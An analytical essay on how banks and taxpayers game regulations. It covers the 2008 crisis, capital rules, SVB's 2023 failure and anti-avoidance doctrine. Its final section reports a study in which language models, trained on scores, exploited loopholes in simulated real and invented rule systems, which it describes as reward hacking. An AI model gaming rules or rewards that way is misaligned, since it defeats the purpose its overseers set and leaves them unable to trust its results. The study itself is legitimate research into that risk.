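Economists at New York University's Stern School of Business called banks' game of borrowing more while keeping the risk "the ultimate reason for collapse of the financial system". They calculated that about 30 per cent of all AAA asset-backed securities stayed in the banking system, or 50 per cent including those in conduits and similar vehicles that banks had promised to support. FinRegRag's *Regulation & Unintended Consequences* argues that the 2001 rule gave banks a reason to hold the assets at the heart of the crisis.

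Charles Calomiris, an economic historian of banking, disagreed in *Financial Innovation Regulation and Reform*. He had no doubt that banks used securitization partly to avoid capital rules, or that the crisis would have been smaller if the rules had covered everyone who made subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit. But he put more weight on government subsidies for risky mortgages than on gaps in the rules. *Main Causes*, the Cato Institute's testimony to Congress, blames both the capital rules and mortgages with small down payments. In *The Sub-prime Crisis*, Adrian Blundell-Wignall and Paul Atkinson compare cheap money to water filling a dam, and argue that faults in regulation helped determine where the money went.

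There is also good evidence of honest error. In *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012), Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen describe a 2005 report in which Lehman analysts calculated that a pool of subprime loans would lose about 17 per cent if house prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years. This was a fairly good forecast of the damage, but the analysts gave that fall in prices a probability of 5 per cent. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong found that managers who worked in mortgage securitization had not, on average, sold their own homes before the crash, and some had bought bigger ones.

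But lenders and banks also lied. In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries* (2015), Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin found false descriptions of the borrower in roughly one in ten of the securitized loans they examined, such as a property investor listed as an owner-occupier.

Nobody has a credible estimate of how much of the crisis gaming caused. Foote and colleagues are probably right that the bubble would have happened anyway, because many people who could not profit from gaming also believed house prices would keep rising. But a bubble does not have to bring down banks. The fall in American share prices between 2000 and 2002 destroyed a similar amount of wealth to the later fall in house prices, yet no large bank failed, mainly because few people had borrowed to buy shares. Gaming put a large part of the losses from the housing bubble on banks that had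 far too little capital to absorb them.

### What the crisis cost

Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in *How Bad Was It?* (2013) that the United States lost $6 trillion to $14 trillion of output in the crisis, or 40 to 90 per cent of one year's production. Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia of the International Monetary Fund counted only the first few years in *Systemic Banking Crises Revisited* (2018), and estimated losses of about 30 per cent of a year's output for the United States and over 100 per cent for Ireland.

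These figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the crisis. John Fernald, Robert Hall, James Stock and Mark Watson, in *The Disappointing Recovery of Output after 2009* (2017), attributed most of the weak recovery to slower productivity growth and to fewer people in work or looking for it, and argued that both trends began before the crisis. If so, the true loss is nearer the lower figures. But even $6 trillion is about a thousand times what the Son of BOSS tax shelter cost. If the banks' saving of 0.4 per cent applied to $1.3 trillion of conduit debt, they gained about $5 billion a year.

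Rescuing the banks cost governments much less than the crisis cost in lost output. The Congressional Budget Office puts the final cost of the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the main American rescue fund, at about $31 billion, because banks repaid most of the money. Deborah Lucas, in *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), objected that such figures leave out the cost of the risk taxpayers took. Including that risk and the rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, she estimated the cost at $498 billion, about 3.5 per cent of a year's American output. Britain sold its last shares in NatWest, formerly Royal Bank of Scotland, in May 2025, and recovered about £35 billion of the £45.5 billion it had put in. Ireland spent roughly 40 per cent of a year's output on its banks.

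### The quiet decades

The United States had no general banking panic between 1934 and 2007. Before then, panics had come every ten to fifteen years, depending on which ones historians count. At that rate, the chance of 73 years without one would have been less than 1 per cent, so the risk had clearly fallen. Deposit insurance, which began in 1934, gave most depositors no reason to run. Gary Gorton, in *Misunderstanding Financial Crises* (2012), also credits limits on competition, which made a banking licence too valuable to risk losing. Money market funds and other competitors later reduced that value.

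However, the same 73 years are weak evidence about once-a-century disasters, because gaps that long would occur almost half the time. Some years were also calm only because officials let banks hide their losses. Large American banks had lent heavily to Latin American governments that stopped paying in 1982. William Seidman, who later chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), wrote that seven or eight of the ten largest banks might have been insolvent if regulators had made them set aside half of what those countries owed. The banks had time to earn enough to cover their losses, but many savings and loan associations, which specialised in mortgages, did not, and closing them cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

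Some other countries did better for much longer. In *Fragile by Design* (2014), Calomiris and Stephen Haber found that 34 of 117 countries had no banking crisis between 1970 and 2010. Only six of those also had plentiful credit: Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Malta, New Zealand and Singapore. Canada has had no systemic crisis since 1839, while the United States has had twelve.

Calomiris and Haber attribute the difference between the American and Canadian records to politics. In the nineteenth century, small American banks and farmers persuaded states to stop banks from opening branches, which left thousands of tiny banks, each dependent on its local economy. Canada's constitution gave control of banking to the national government, which let a few large banks operate nationwide and regularly reviewed their charters. Canada's record is good evidence that gaming need not end in disaster, because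 a shortage of clever bankers cannot explain it.

*Fragile by Design* is less convincing on 2008. It argues that large banks won approval for mergers by promising community groups that they would make risky mortgages, which spread low lending standards through the market. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that only 6 per cent of high-cost loans had any connection to the Community Reinvestment Act, the law that gave those groups their influence. Canada's banks also relied on some government support during the crisis, when the government bought about C$69 billion of insured mortgages from them.

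### What the repairs changed

Basel III, which regulators agreed in 2010 and later extended, requires banks to hold more and better capital. Common shareholders' money had to cover only about 2 per cent of risk-weighted assets under Basel I, and now has to cover at least 7 per cent, and more at the largest banks. Basel III also sets an international minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent. The conduits in the table would face full or nearly full capital requirements today, because regulators closed most of the gap between the capital required for a promise of cash and for a promise to cover losses. At the large American banks that take the Federal Reserve's stress tests, common equity rose from about 5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to more than 12 per cent.

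The reforms let banks keep using internal models. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked banks to assess the same imaginary loans, and found that the differences between their models could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 per cent to 8 or 12. The Committee responded with a floor that stops a bank's weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of the standard formula's figure. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Behn and colleagues argue that Basel III added complexity to a system that was already too complex, and that simpler and more transparent rules would work better.

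Banks can game even a simple leverage ratio. In several countries they reported only its value on the last day of the quarter. Benjamin Munyan found in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Market* (2015) that foreign banks' dealers pulled an average of $170 billion out of one American lending market at the end of each quarter and came back a few days later. American banks, which had to report averages, did not do this. The Basel Committee later told banks to publish averages for some of their assets.

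In a stress test, supervisors calculate how much each large bank would lose in an imagined recession, and banks with too little capital left must hold more or pay out less to shareholders. In the first American test, in 2009, ten of nineteen banks needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Since the scenarios change every year, the tests should be harder to game than fixed risk weights. But Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala, in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016), found that each bank's projected losses closely tracked those of the year before, so a bank could learn from past results what to avoid.

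Investors were less convinced than regulators that the reforms had made banks safer. In *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures* (2016), Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers found that the share prices of large banks were about as volatile as before the crisis, although the banks held much more capital, which should have made the prices steadier. They suggested that banks had become less profitable, so their true value had not risen with their accounting capital. Banks came through the sudden recession of 2020 well, but central banks and governments were supporting the whole economy, so it was not a clean test of the reforms.

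### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term government-backed bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. Accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds it says it will keep until they mature. At the end of 2022 SVB's losses on these bonds were about $15 billion, nearly as much as its capital of about $16 billion. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. By the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion, and regulators closed the bank. Signature Bank failed two days later and First Republic in May. Together the three held more assets than the 25 American banks the FDIC closed in 2008.

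The Federal Reserve's own review, published by Vice Chair Michael Barr in April 2023, describes what looks like a bank gaming its own model. In 2022 the model showed SVB taking more interest-rate risk than its limits allowed. The bank changed its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, and the model then showed less risk, although the bank held the same bonds. Other banks used a similar method. João Granja and colleagues found in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) that American banks relabelled about $1 trillion of securities as bonds to be held to maturity, and that the most vulnerable banks were more likely to do so.

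Supervisors had noticed much of this, but as with most of the tax schemes, they took longer to act than to spot the problem. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021 examiners criticised its plans for coping with a loss of funding, and in 2022 they downgraded its management. They then spent more than seven months preparing a formal agreement that the bank never received.

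Michelle Bowman, who later replaced Barr as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, argued instead that examiners had spread their attention over paperwork and procedures when they should have concentrated on the obvious danger. Both accounts fit the 31 findings, but Barr wanted more forceful supervision and tougher rules, while Bowman wanted fewer findings.

The consequences were much smaller than in 2008. The failures cost the FDIC's insurance fund close to $40 billion, which other banks are covering through fees, and no recession followed. But the government contained the panic by protecting every depositor at SVB and Signature, including those with far more than the insured $250,000, and by lending to other banks against bonds at their face value.

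### Whether reform fades

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, predicted in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reforms would weaken with time. After a crash, voters are angry enough to overcome the banks' influence, and Congress passes strict laws. Voters then lose interest, while banks keep pressing regulators and Congress until the rules are weaker. Coffee calls this the "regulatory sine curve".

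The American record since 2010 fits his account fairly well. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter standards on banks with more than $50 billion of assets. In 2018, after lobbying by SVB's chief executive and others, Congress raised the threshold at which those standards applied automatically to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve then eased several rules for banks between the two sizes, which delayed SVB's first stress test until 2024. According to Barr's review, SVB would have been about 9 per cent short of the easily sold assets it needed under the older rules in December 2022.

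The 2018 change probably made SVB's failure more likely, but it is hard to show that the old rules would have prevented it. The bank could have closed a 9 per cent gap without selling most of its long-term bonds. The stress tests of the time would not have helped much either, because in their main scenario interest rates fell.

After the 2023 bank failures, the push for stricter rules lasted about two years. In July 2023, regulators proposed raising large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent to complete Basel III in the United States. Banks campaigned against the plan, including with television advertisements during American football games. In September 2024, Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve announced a revision that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by 9 per cent. Regulators dropped that version too after the change of government in 2025. Their 2026 proposal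 would leave the largest banks' requirements unchanged or slightly lower.

Regulators have also loosened the leverage ratio. Since April 2026 the main banking subsidiaries of America's eight largest banking groups have needed capital equal to at most 4 per cent of their total exposures, down from 6 per cent. The agencies argued that the old ratio discouraged banks from holding safe government debt, and that the parent companies could pay out little of the capital this freed because other rules still limit them. Barr voted against the change. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve also proposed to publish its stress test models and scenarios for comment before using them, which is fairer to banks but makes the tests easier to game. It plans to cut its Washington supervision staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026.

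Other countries have followed more cautiously. Britain postponed its last Basel III rules to January 2027, and the European Union delayed the part that covers trading, both citing uncertainty about what the United States would do. In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for the banking system's capital from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets. Switzerland has instead sought stricter rules. Credit Suisse comfortably met its capital requirements until customers fled in March 2023, and the government has since tried to make UBS, which took it over, hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries.

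Coffee's critics deny that loosening the rules always makes them worse. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that Congress legislates after a crash with little idea of what went wrong, and that such laws should expire unless Congress renews them. On this view, some loosening removes mistakes. Protections have also lasted better than a sine curve would suggest. Deposit insurance has lasted more than ninety years, and large American banks still have more than twice as much common equity, relative to their risk-weighted assets, as in early 2009. Even if every planned loosening goes ahead, the rules will still be much stricter than in 2007.

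### Lending moves outside the banks

Stricter rules for banks have pushed some lending to firms the rules do not cover. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru, 2018) found that lenders other than banks nearly doubled their share of new American mortgages between 2007 and 2015. The paper attributed about 60 per cent of this growth to heavier regulation of banks and about 30 per cent to technology.

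The same thing happened with loans to companies that already had heavy debts. In 2013 American regulators told banks to be more careful with such loans. Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos found in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2018) that the banks under the closest supervision cut this lending and that other lenders took over much of it. Those lenders then borrowed more from banks, so part of the risk returned to the banks. Two of the regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025.

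Private credit funds, which raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy people and lend it directly to companies, now manage well over $1.5 trillion. One reason banks lend to these funds is that it can require less capital than lending to the companies directly, much as in the worked example. If a bank lends $100 million to mid-sized companies, the loans have a weight of 100 per cent, and at 8 per cent the bank needs $8 million of capital. If a fund makes the same loans and the bank lends the fund $65 million, with first claim on repayment, the weight can be 20 per cent, and the bank needs about $1 million.

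This is much safer than a conduit, because the fund's investors do take the first $35 million of losses and generally cannot withdraw their money in a panic. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025), by Sergey Chernenko, Robert Ialenti and David Scharfstein, examined business development companies, a type of private credit fund that reports publicly, and found that the typical fund had capital of about 36 per cent when measured by the rules for banks. On this evidence, some of the displacement moved risk to investors who can bear it, as securitization was supposed to do before 2007.

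Viral Acharya, Nicola Cetorelli and Bruce Tuckman argue in *Where Do Banks End and NBFIs Begin?* (2024) that treating banks and nonbank lenders as separate sectors is misleading. The two now depend on each other heavily, since banks supply nonbank lenders with loans and emergency credit lines. American banks' loans to other financial firms have passed $1 trillion. In September 2025 two borrowers that relied heavily on such financing, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor, went bankrupt amid allegations that they had pledged the same assets to more than one lender. JPMorgan lost $170 million on Tricolor. The loss was small for JPMorgan, but the examiners who supervise the bank could not have inspected Tricolor's own books. American banks have had to break down their loans to other financial firms by type of borrower only since the end of 2024, so the data do not yet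 cover a full economic cycle.

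## What kept the losses limited where they were limited?

JPMorgan could absorb its loss on Tricolor, just as states absorbed the losses from tax schemes. Six things may explain why most gaming has stayed at a bearable scale. Gamers depend on the system they game, and gaming costs them money. Courts can look past the wording of a law to its purpose, and states can collect unpaid tax years later. People who know about a scheme may reveal it. Governments can also change the rules or cover a loss. Each has worked in some cases and failed in others, and most were weak in banking before 2008.

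### Gamers need the system

People who game the rules have a reason not to ruin the state, because they depend on it. A barrister who sells opinions on tax law needs courts that take those opinions seriously, and the theatre investors need a state that honours its tax reliefs. Wealthy clients also want enforceable contracts and a stable currency.

This need also gives overseers something to withhold. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) describes how London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017. It cited public safety and Uber's use elsewhere of a program called Greyball, which showed a fake version of the app to officials investigating the company. Uber could not keep its London passengers by moving to another country. In 2018 it won back a licence, shorter than usual, after agreeing to new managers in London, a system for reporting alleged crimes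 and an independent board to oversee its British business. Pollman argues that a company can easily escape a law unless doing so means giving up the customers, staff and investors it wants.

This limit fails when people can escape a law without giving up anything that comes with it. After lawsuits in the Netherlands, the founders of the music-sharing service Kazaa sold it to a company in Vanuatu, a country that had no copyright law.

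A more serious weakness is that each gamer causes only a tiny share of the harm. An investor who saves £45,000 does not noticeably weaken the state, and if he refuses the scheme, others will still join. Bankers needed a working financial system more than almost anyone, yet competition kept them lending. In July 2007 Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive, said of loans for company buyouts that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". BNP Paribas froze some of its funds a month later.

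### What gaming costs

In *Regulatory Arbitrage*, a 2010 article in the Texas Law Review, the law professor Victor Fleischer argues that firms often accept a clumsier and more expensive deal because it saves them more in tax or regulatory costs. Lawyers usually assume instead that firms design deals to be as cheap as possible to run. Gaming pays only while the saving is larger than the extra cost of the deal.

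Some of the extra cost comes from making a more complicated deal. A foreigner who owns American shares normally pays 30 per cent tax on the dividends. He can instead sign a swap, a contract in which a bank pays him the value of the dividends and any rise in the share price. Suppose the dividends are $100,000 a year and the bank and his lawyers charge $15,000. He avoids $30,000 of tax and gains $15,000 after fees. If the dividends are only $10,000 and the fees are $5,000, the fees exceed the $3,000 of tax he would avoid. Small investors therefore have less reason to game the tax than large ones.

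The investor also faces information costs, because he has to understand the contract and watch the bank's finances. The bank may fail, and it knows more about its own condition than he does. Lehman Brothers, which sold swaps of this kind, went bankrupt in 2008. The investor also gives up the votes that come with shares.

Secrecy can also cost a company money. A structure that confuses the tax authority also confuses shareholders and lenders, who may pay less for the company's shares or charge it more for loans. Managers can hide their own mistakes or theft in a structure that few people understand, which leads to agency costs, the losses that owners suffer when managers serve themselves. Mihir Desai and Dhammika Dharmapala found in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Firm Value* (2009) that avoidance did not raise the market value of the average American company, but did raise the value of companies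 with many institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, who can monitor managers.

Fleischer also lists legal and political constraints, as well as lawyers' professional standards and ethics, but he considers those standards and ethics almost trivial. Politics may even help the best-connected firms, which can bargain with officials over how the rules will apply to a deal.

Lawmakers can discourage gaming by granting a tax benefit only to people who take a real business or market risk. Raskolnikov's *Relational Tax Planning Under Risk-Based Rules* describes how planners get around such rules with informal promises. Suppose a bank assures a client, with nothing in writing, that he will not lose money. The client no longer faces the risk that prices will fall, only the risk that the bank will break its word, which is small if the bank wants his business next year.

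Costs don't limit gaming when the gamed version of a deal is nearly identical to the ordinary one. In the early 1980s investment banks promoted bonds that paid no yearly interest. An investor might pay $100 and receive $200 ten years later. Many investors owed no tax until the end, while the issuing company deducted part of the $100 difference as interest every year. For many buyers the bond was as good as an ordinary one, so little discouraged them, and Congress had to change the law.

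Drawbacks also fail to deter tax avoidance if the tax is heavy enough. According to one account Fleischer cites, small landowners in the later Roman Empire sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, and kept farming the same land, until the emperor Valens banned the practice in 368.

### Judging by purpose

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to sell valuable shares that her company held in another company. If her company had handed them to her directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. American law did not tax shareholders on a company reorganisation, so she moved the shares into a new company, closed it six days after creating it and took the shares out. She then sold them for $133,333 and paid the lower tax on a capital gain. Although every step followed the statute, the Supreme Court ruled against her in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) because the new company had no business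 purpose and Congress had not meant the reorganisation rules to cover such a transaction.

Four months later, British judges reached the opposite result in the Duke of Westminster's case (reported in 1936). The Duke could not deduct his gardener's wages from his income, but he could deduct yearly payments promised in a formal deed. He signed such a deed and let the gardener know that he should claim only the part of his wages that the deed did not cover. Four of the five judges in the House of Lords accepted this because the deed was genuine and created legal rights. Judges in both countries agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but disagreed about whether a court may consider an arrangement's purpose.

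The Ramsay case brought the British position closer to the American one. Ramsay, a farming company, had made a large taxable gain. It bought a small company, lent it money in two equal loans, and used a right in the contract to move all the interest from one loan to the other. The second loan rose in value, and Ramsay sold it for a gain that it claimed was exempt from tax. The shares in the small company lost about as much, and Ramsay set that loss against its taxable gain. In 1981 the House of Lords looked at the steps as a whole, found that they had produced no gain or loss apart from fees, and refused the deduction. But judges still have to find a purpose in the statute, and some tax statutes are so technical that this is hard, which is how taxpayers could still win in 2011.

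Both countries have since written the idea into legislation. Under the American economic substance rule of 2010, a transaction that the doctrine covers must meaningfully change the taxpayer's position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. The penalty is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer did not disclose the deal, and a lawyer's opinion is no defence. The British general anti-avoidance rule of 2013 is narrower, because it cancels an advantage only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable thing to do. An independent panel advises on cases. Since 2016 the penalty has been 60 per cent.

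These are what Fleischer calls "shotgun" rules. A "rifleshot" rule blocks one trick that lawmakers can foresee. For example, an American investment fund can avoid certain regulations if it has fewer than 100 owners. Without a further rule, a manager could sell shares to 99 partnerships of 99 people each and reach 9,801 investors, so the law counts the people behind a partnership when the structure looks like an attempt to get around the limit.

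David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the best-known argument for broad standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). Lawyers usually recommend precise rules for common situations and vague standards for rare ones, because a detailed rule isn't worth writing if it will seldom apply. Weisbach pointed out that in tax, a mistake in a rule makes rare transactions common. Suppose a rule mistakenly undertaxes a deal that ten companies a year make. Once advisers notice, thousands of companies will make that deal. Lawmakers then patch the rule, advisers look for mistakes in the patch, and the law grows more complicated. A standard that lets officials cancel the tax benefits of abusive deals removes much of the reward for finding mistakes, so the rules can stay simpler.

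The main objection to standards is that they make the law less certain. A company with a good commercial reason for a deal may not know for years whether a court will accept it, and officials gain power to decide after the fact what the law meant. Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose 2011 study led to the British rule, rejected a broader version because he thought it could discourage sensible tax planning. Weisbach had argued in *Ten Truths about Tax Shelters* (2001) that society loses little when people give up borderline planning, since planning produces nothing and only moves money from the state to the taxpayer. This argument is convincing for a scheme like the theatre partnership, which nobody would join without the tax saving, but less convincing for a dispute over prices within a multinational group, where the business is real and the right price is uncertain.

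A broad rule's effect also depends on how judges interpret it. Australia had a general anti-avoidance section in its tax law when promoters began stripping companies in the 1970s. The High Court had interpreted the section so narrowly that it caught very little, and in the Slutzkin case the court refused to apply it to the sellers. Parliament replaced the section in 1981.

### Collecting the tax later

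A state that misses a scheme at first can still demand the tax later, with interest and penalties. This recovers some of the loss and should discourage people from joining if they expect it. In the theatre scheme, each investor puts in £20,000 and saves £45,000 in tax, a profit of £25,000. Ignoring interest, an investor who has to repay the £45,000 loses £20,000, so joining is profitable on average if the chance of having to repay is below about 56 per cent. A penalty of 40 per cent of the tax adds £18,000 and lowers that threshold to about 40 per cent. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the average profit is still £18,700 even with the penalty. Penalties of this size therefore don't discourage people much unless the authority catches a large share of them.

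Pursuing past schemes worked fairly well against the Son of BOSS investors, most of whom were still rich when the IRS found them. It worked badly against the stripped Australian companies, which had nothing left to take, and against British workers who had already spent their loans. It also often leaves promoters with their fees. The British Parliament has tried to fix both problems. Since 2014 HMRC has been able to demand disputed tax up front from users of disclosed schemes, so they no longer gain by keeping the money during a long court case. A 2017 law lets HMRC charge people who enabled a defeated scheme a penalty equal to their fees.

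### Do audits and anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance?

The best evidence on audits comes from Britain, where HMRC audits some people at random. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) uses more than 53,000 of these random audits to compare people who were audited with similar people who were not. Those who were audited reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, and the extra tax came to about 1.5 times what the audits themselves had raised. However, the audits covered ordinary self-assessed taxpayers and mostly uncovered mistakes and evasion rather than legal avoidance.

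Skilled avoiders may respond differently. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (2001), by Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian, describes an experiment in which Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Low- and middle-income taxpayers then reported more tax than a control group, especially those who ran businesses or farms, but high-income taxpayers reported much less. The researchers suggested that rich taxpayers may treat an audit as a negotiation and open with a low offer.

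*Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman, 2012) estimated that raising the chance of an IRS audit from 19 to 37 per cent increased the tax companies paid by nearly 2 per cent of their profits, which was about 7 per cent more tax. That is a modest effect for almost doubling the chance of an audit. The estimate comes from comparing companies of different sizes in different years, so other changes could explain part of it.

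In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (2015), Jason DeBacker and colleagues followed individual companies and found that they avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then sharply cut back. The companies probably expected the IRS to leave them alone for a while after the audit. A well-advised company may therefore learn from an audit when it is safe to game. Continuous supervision, like that of large banks, avoids this problem, though it did not prevent the failures of 2008.

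There is much less evidence on general anti-avoidance rules, because a country usually applies one to everybody at once, which leaves no comparison group. British avoidance fell a great deal after 2005–06, but Britain adopted its rule in 2013 and applied it only to new arrangements, so the rule cannot explain the early part of the fall. Disclosure, court victories and demands for early payment also played a part.

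The evidence on narrower rules is better. In *At a Cost* (2018), Ruud de Mooij and Li Liu used company data from 27 countries to study rules on the prices that companies in the same multinational group charge each other. When a country introduced such rules, the multinationals' local subsidiaries cut their investment by more than 11 per cent compared with domestic companies. Investment by the groups as a whole did not fall significantly, so the groups probably moved it to other countries. This suggests that the rules affected the companies, but that lost investment offsets part of the gain for a country acting alone.

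### People who talk

A large scheme needs many people, and any of them can expose it. If each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of talking in a given year, ten people have about a 90 per cent chance of keeping the secret for the year, while 300 people have about a 5 per cent chance. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez argue that this risk of exposure helps explain why large firms mostly report wages honestly.

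Leaks have exposed a good deal of tax evasion. For example, a former employee of the Liechtenstein bank LGT sold its customer records to the German government. Leaks do less against avoidance, which often isn't secret, and they help only if somebody acts on them. In May 2008 Matthew Lee, a senior vice president at Lehman, wrote to his managers raising concerns about the bank's accounts, and he soon told its auditors about the end-of-quarter sales. The auditors did not pass this on to the board's audit committee, according to the bankruptcy investigator, and Lehman failed that September.

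### Changing the rules and covering the loss

Ordinary trading profits tend to disappear as people chase them. If something sells for $1 in one place and $2 in another, traders buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive until the prices meet. Partnoy shows that profits from gaming a rule don't disappear this way. Suppose a bank that holds a $100 share must also hold capital that costs it $1, while an equivalent contract needs capital that costs only 50 cents. However many banks switch to the contract, the share still costs 50 cents more to hold. The gain lasts until somebody changes the rule, so the power to rewrite rules matters more than market corrections.

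The British government used this power to stop the property-loss scheme in eight days. It could act quickly because the promoter had disclosed the scheme and few people would defend it. The American easement industry had allies in Congress and delayed a similar change for five years.

A treasury or central bank can also cover a loss, which allows time to repair the rules. The American authorities did so in March 2023. But this works only if the state is large enough relative to the loss. By 2008 Iceland's three main banks had assets of roughly ten times the country's yearly output, and much of their debt was in foreign currencies that Iceland's central bank could not create. All three collapsed within a week that October, and foreign lenders bore most of the losses.

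Expecting a rescue can also make the losses larger. Kane writes that investors may treat a risky instrument as perfectly safe if they think the authorities will be afraid not to cover its losses. Borrowers can then raise more money, and more cheaply, than the risk justifies.

### Why the limits were weaker in banking

| Limit | When it acts | In tax | In banking before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamers need the system | Before the damage | Weak for any one gamer | Weak, because competition pushed banks to keep lending |
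| Cost of gaming | Before | Strong for small taxpayers, weaker for large companies | Weak, because conduits cost much less than holding capital |
| Judging by purpose | After, though the threat can deter | Fairly strong where courts accept it | Weak, because regulators had approved the main exemptions |
| Collecting later | After, though the threat can deter | Strong if the gamer still has the money | Very weak |
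| People who talk | Before or after | Strong against evasion, weaker against avoidance | Weak, because most of the gaming was no secret |
| Changing the rules | After the first losses, before later ones | Often slow, but usually in time | Too slow |
| Covering the loss | After | Rarely necessary | Strong in large countries, but very expensive |

Tax systems can rely on limits that act late because tax avoidance moves money without destroying it, so the theatre investor usually still has the money when HMRC wins in court. A bank that lends $300,000 on a house worth $200,000 cannot recover the difference from whoever has it unless it can trace the seller's gain and prove fraud. Some bankers did keep large sums. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at each of Lehman and Bear Stearns, another investment bank that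 collapsed in 2008, together took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Even if a court had recovered all of it, it would have covered only a tiny share of the losses from the crisis.

Tax losses were also easier to limit because they arrive one return at a time, and a taxpayer who wins a case does not cause others to demand their money back the same week. Banks, by contrast, fund themselves with debt that lenders can withdraw at short notice. Gorton and Zhang (2025) argue in *Why Financial Crises Recur* that lawmakers confuse the failure of single banks with a crisis of the whole system, and that making each bank safer is not enough to prevent a crisis. An examiner who takes two years to correct one weak bank may do no harm in ordinary times. But in August 2007 lenders began to leave conduits across the whole market within days, faster than any court or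 legislature could have acted.

Purpose tests could not have helped much either. A judge can cancel a tax advantage that Parliament never intended, but American regulators had deliberately set the low capital charge for conduits after hearing from the industry. Banks also had some choice of supervisor, as Countrywide showed. *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage* (2013) proposes the opposite, an auction in which supervisors would bid for the right to oversee a bank. It also discusses risks, such as supervisors bidding for banks that might later hire them.

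## What happens in experiments when AI systems do the gaming?

The adviser behind the theatre scheme takes £15,000 from each investor, and everyone he employs could expose him. An AI system that designed schemes would cost much less and need fewer accomplices. In the standing-loss model, it would therefore mainly raise the number of new schemes each year. Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems find loopholes, mostly in simulations.

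### Real regulations with the fixes removed

Developers train many language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes a model learns to score well without doing what its developers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu, Mou and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) that regulations resemble these scores because they reward what officials can measure and only partly state their purpose. The researchers tested whether ordinary training on a score would lead a model to find loopholes in the rules.

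The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, they took real regulations in which people had found loopholes, such as American rules on share trading by company insiders, and removed the later fixes. They planted loopholes in another 20, and made the last 20 by rewriting those as stories set in invented worlds, so that a model could not rely on what it had read about real institutions.

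In each simulation, the model reads the rules and a list of what earns and loses points. On a simulated social media platform, for example, a user earns a point for every 1,000 views and loses 100 points if the platform suspends the account. The instructions are to score highly and do not mention loopholes. In each of ten rounds, the model writes six plans, and a separate model, the simulator, works out each plan's actions and score. Training then favours the highest-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch to the rules, and later plans that violate the patch earn nothing.

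For 61.25 per cent of the historical fixes, the main model, Qwen3-30B, wrote a plan that exploited the loophole the fix had closed. Four other models did so for 46 to 52 per cent. In the simulation of American drug patents, the loopholes appeared in roughly the order in which the authorities had dealt with them. The earliest matched a reform that Congress passed in 2003, later ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and others matched bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026.

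These results overstate the effect of training. When the researchers asked the untrained model for 60 plans at once, it rediscovered 53.75 per cent of the fixes. In the invented worlds, it found 60.6 per cent of the planted loopholes, while the trained model found 52.1 per cent. The untrained model had probably read about many of the real loopholes, but that explains its success in the invented worlds less well. Training did produce loopholes that survived longer than those from another search method as patches accumulated. I think the study is better evidence that language models already know a lot about gaming rules than that training teaches them to do it.

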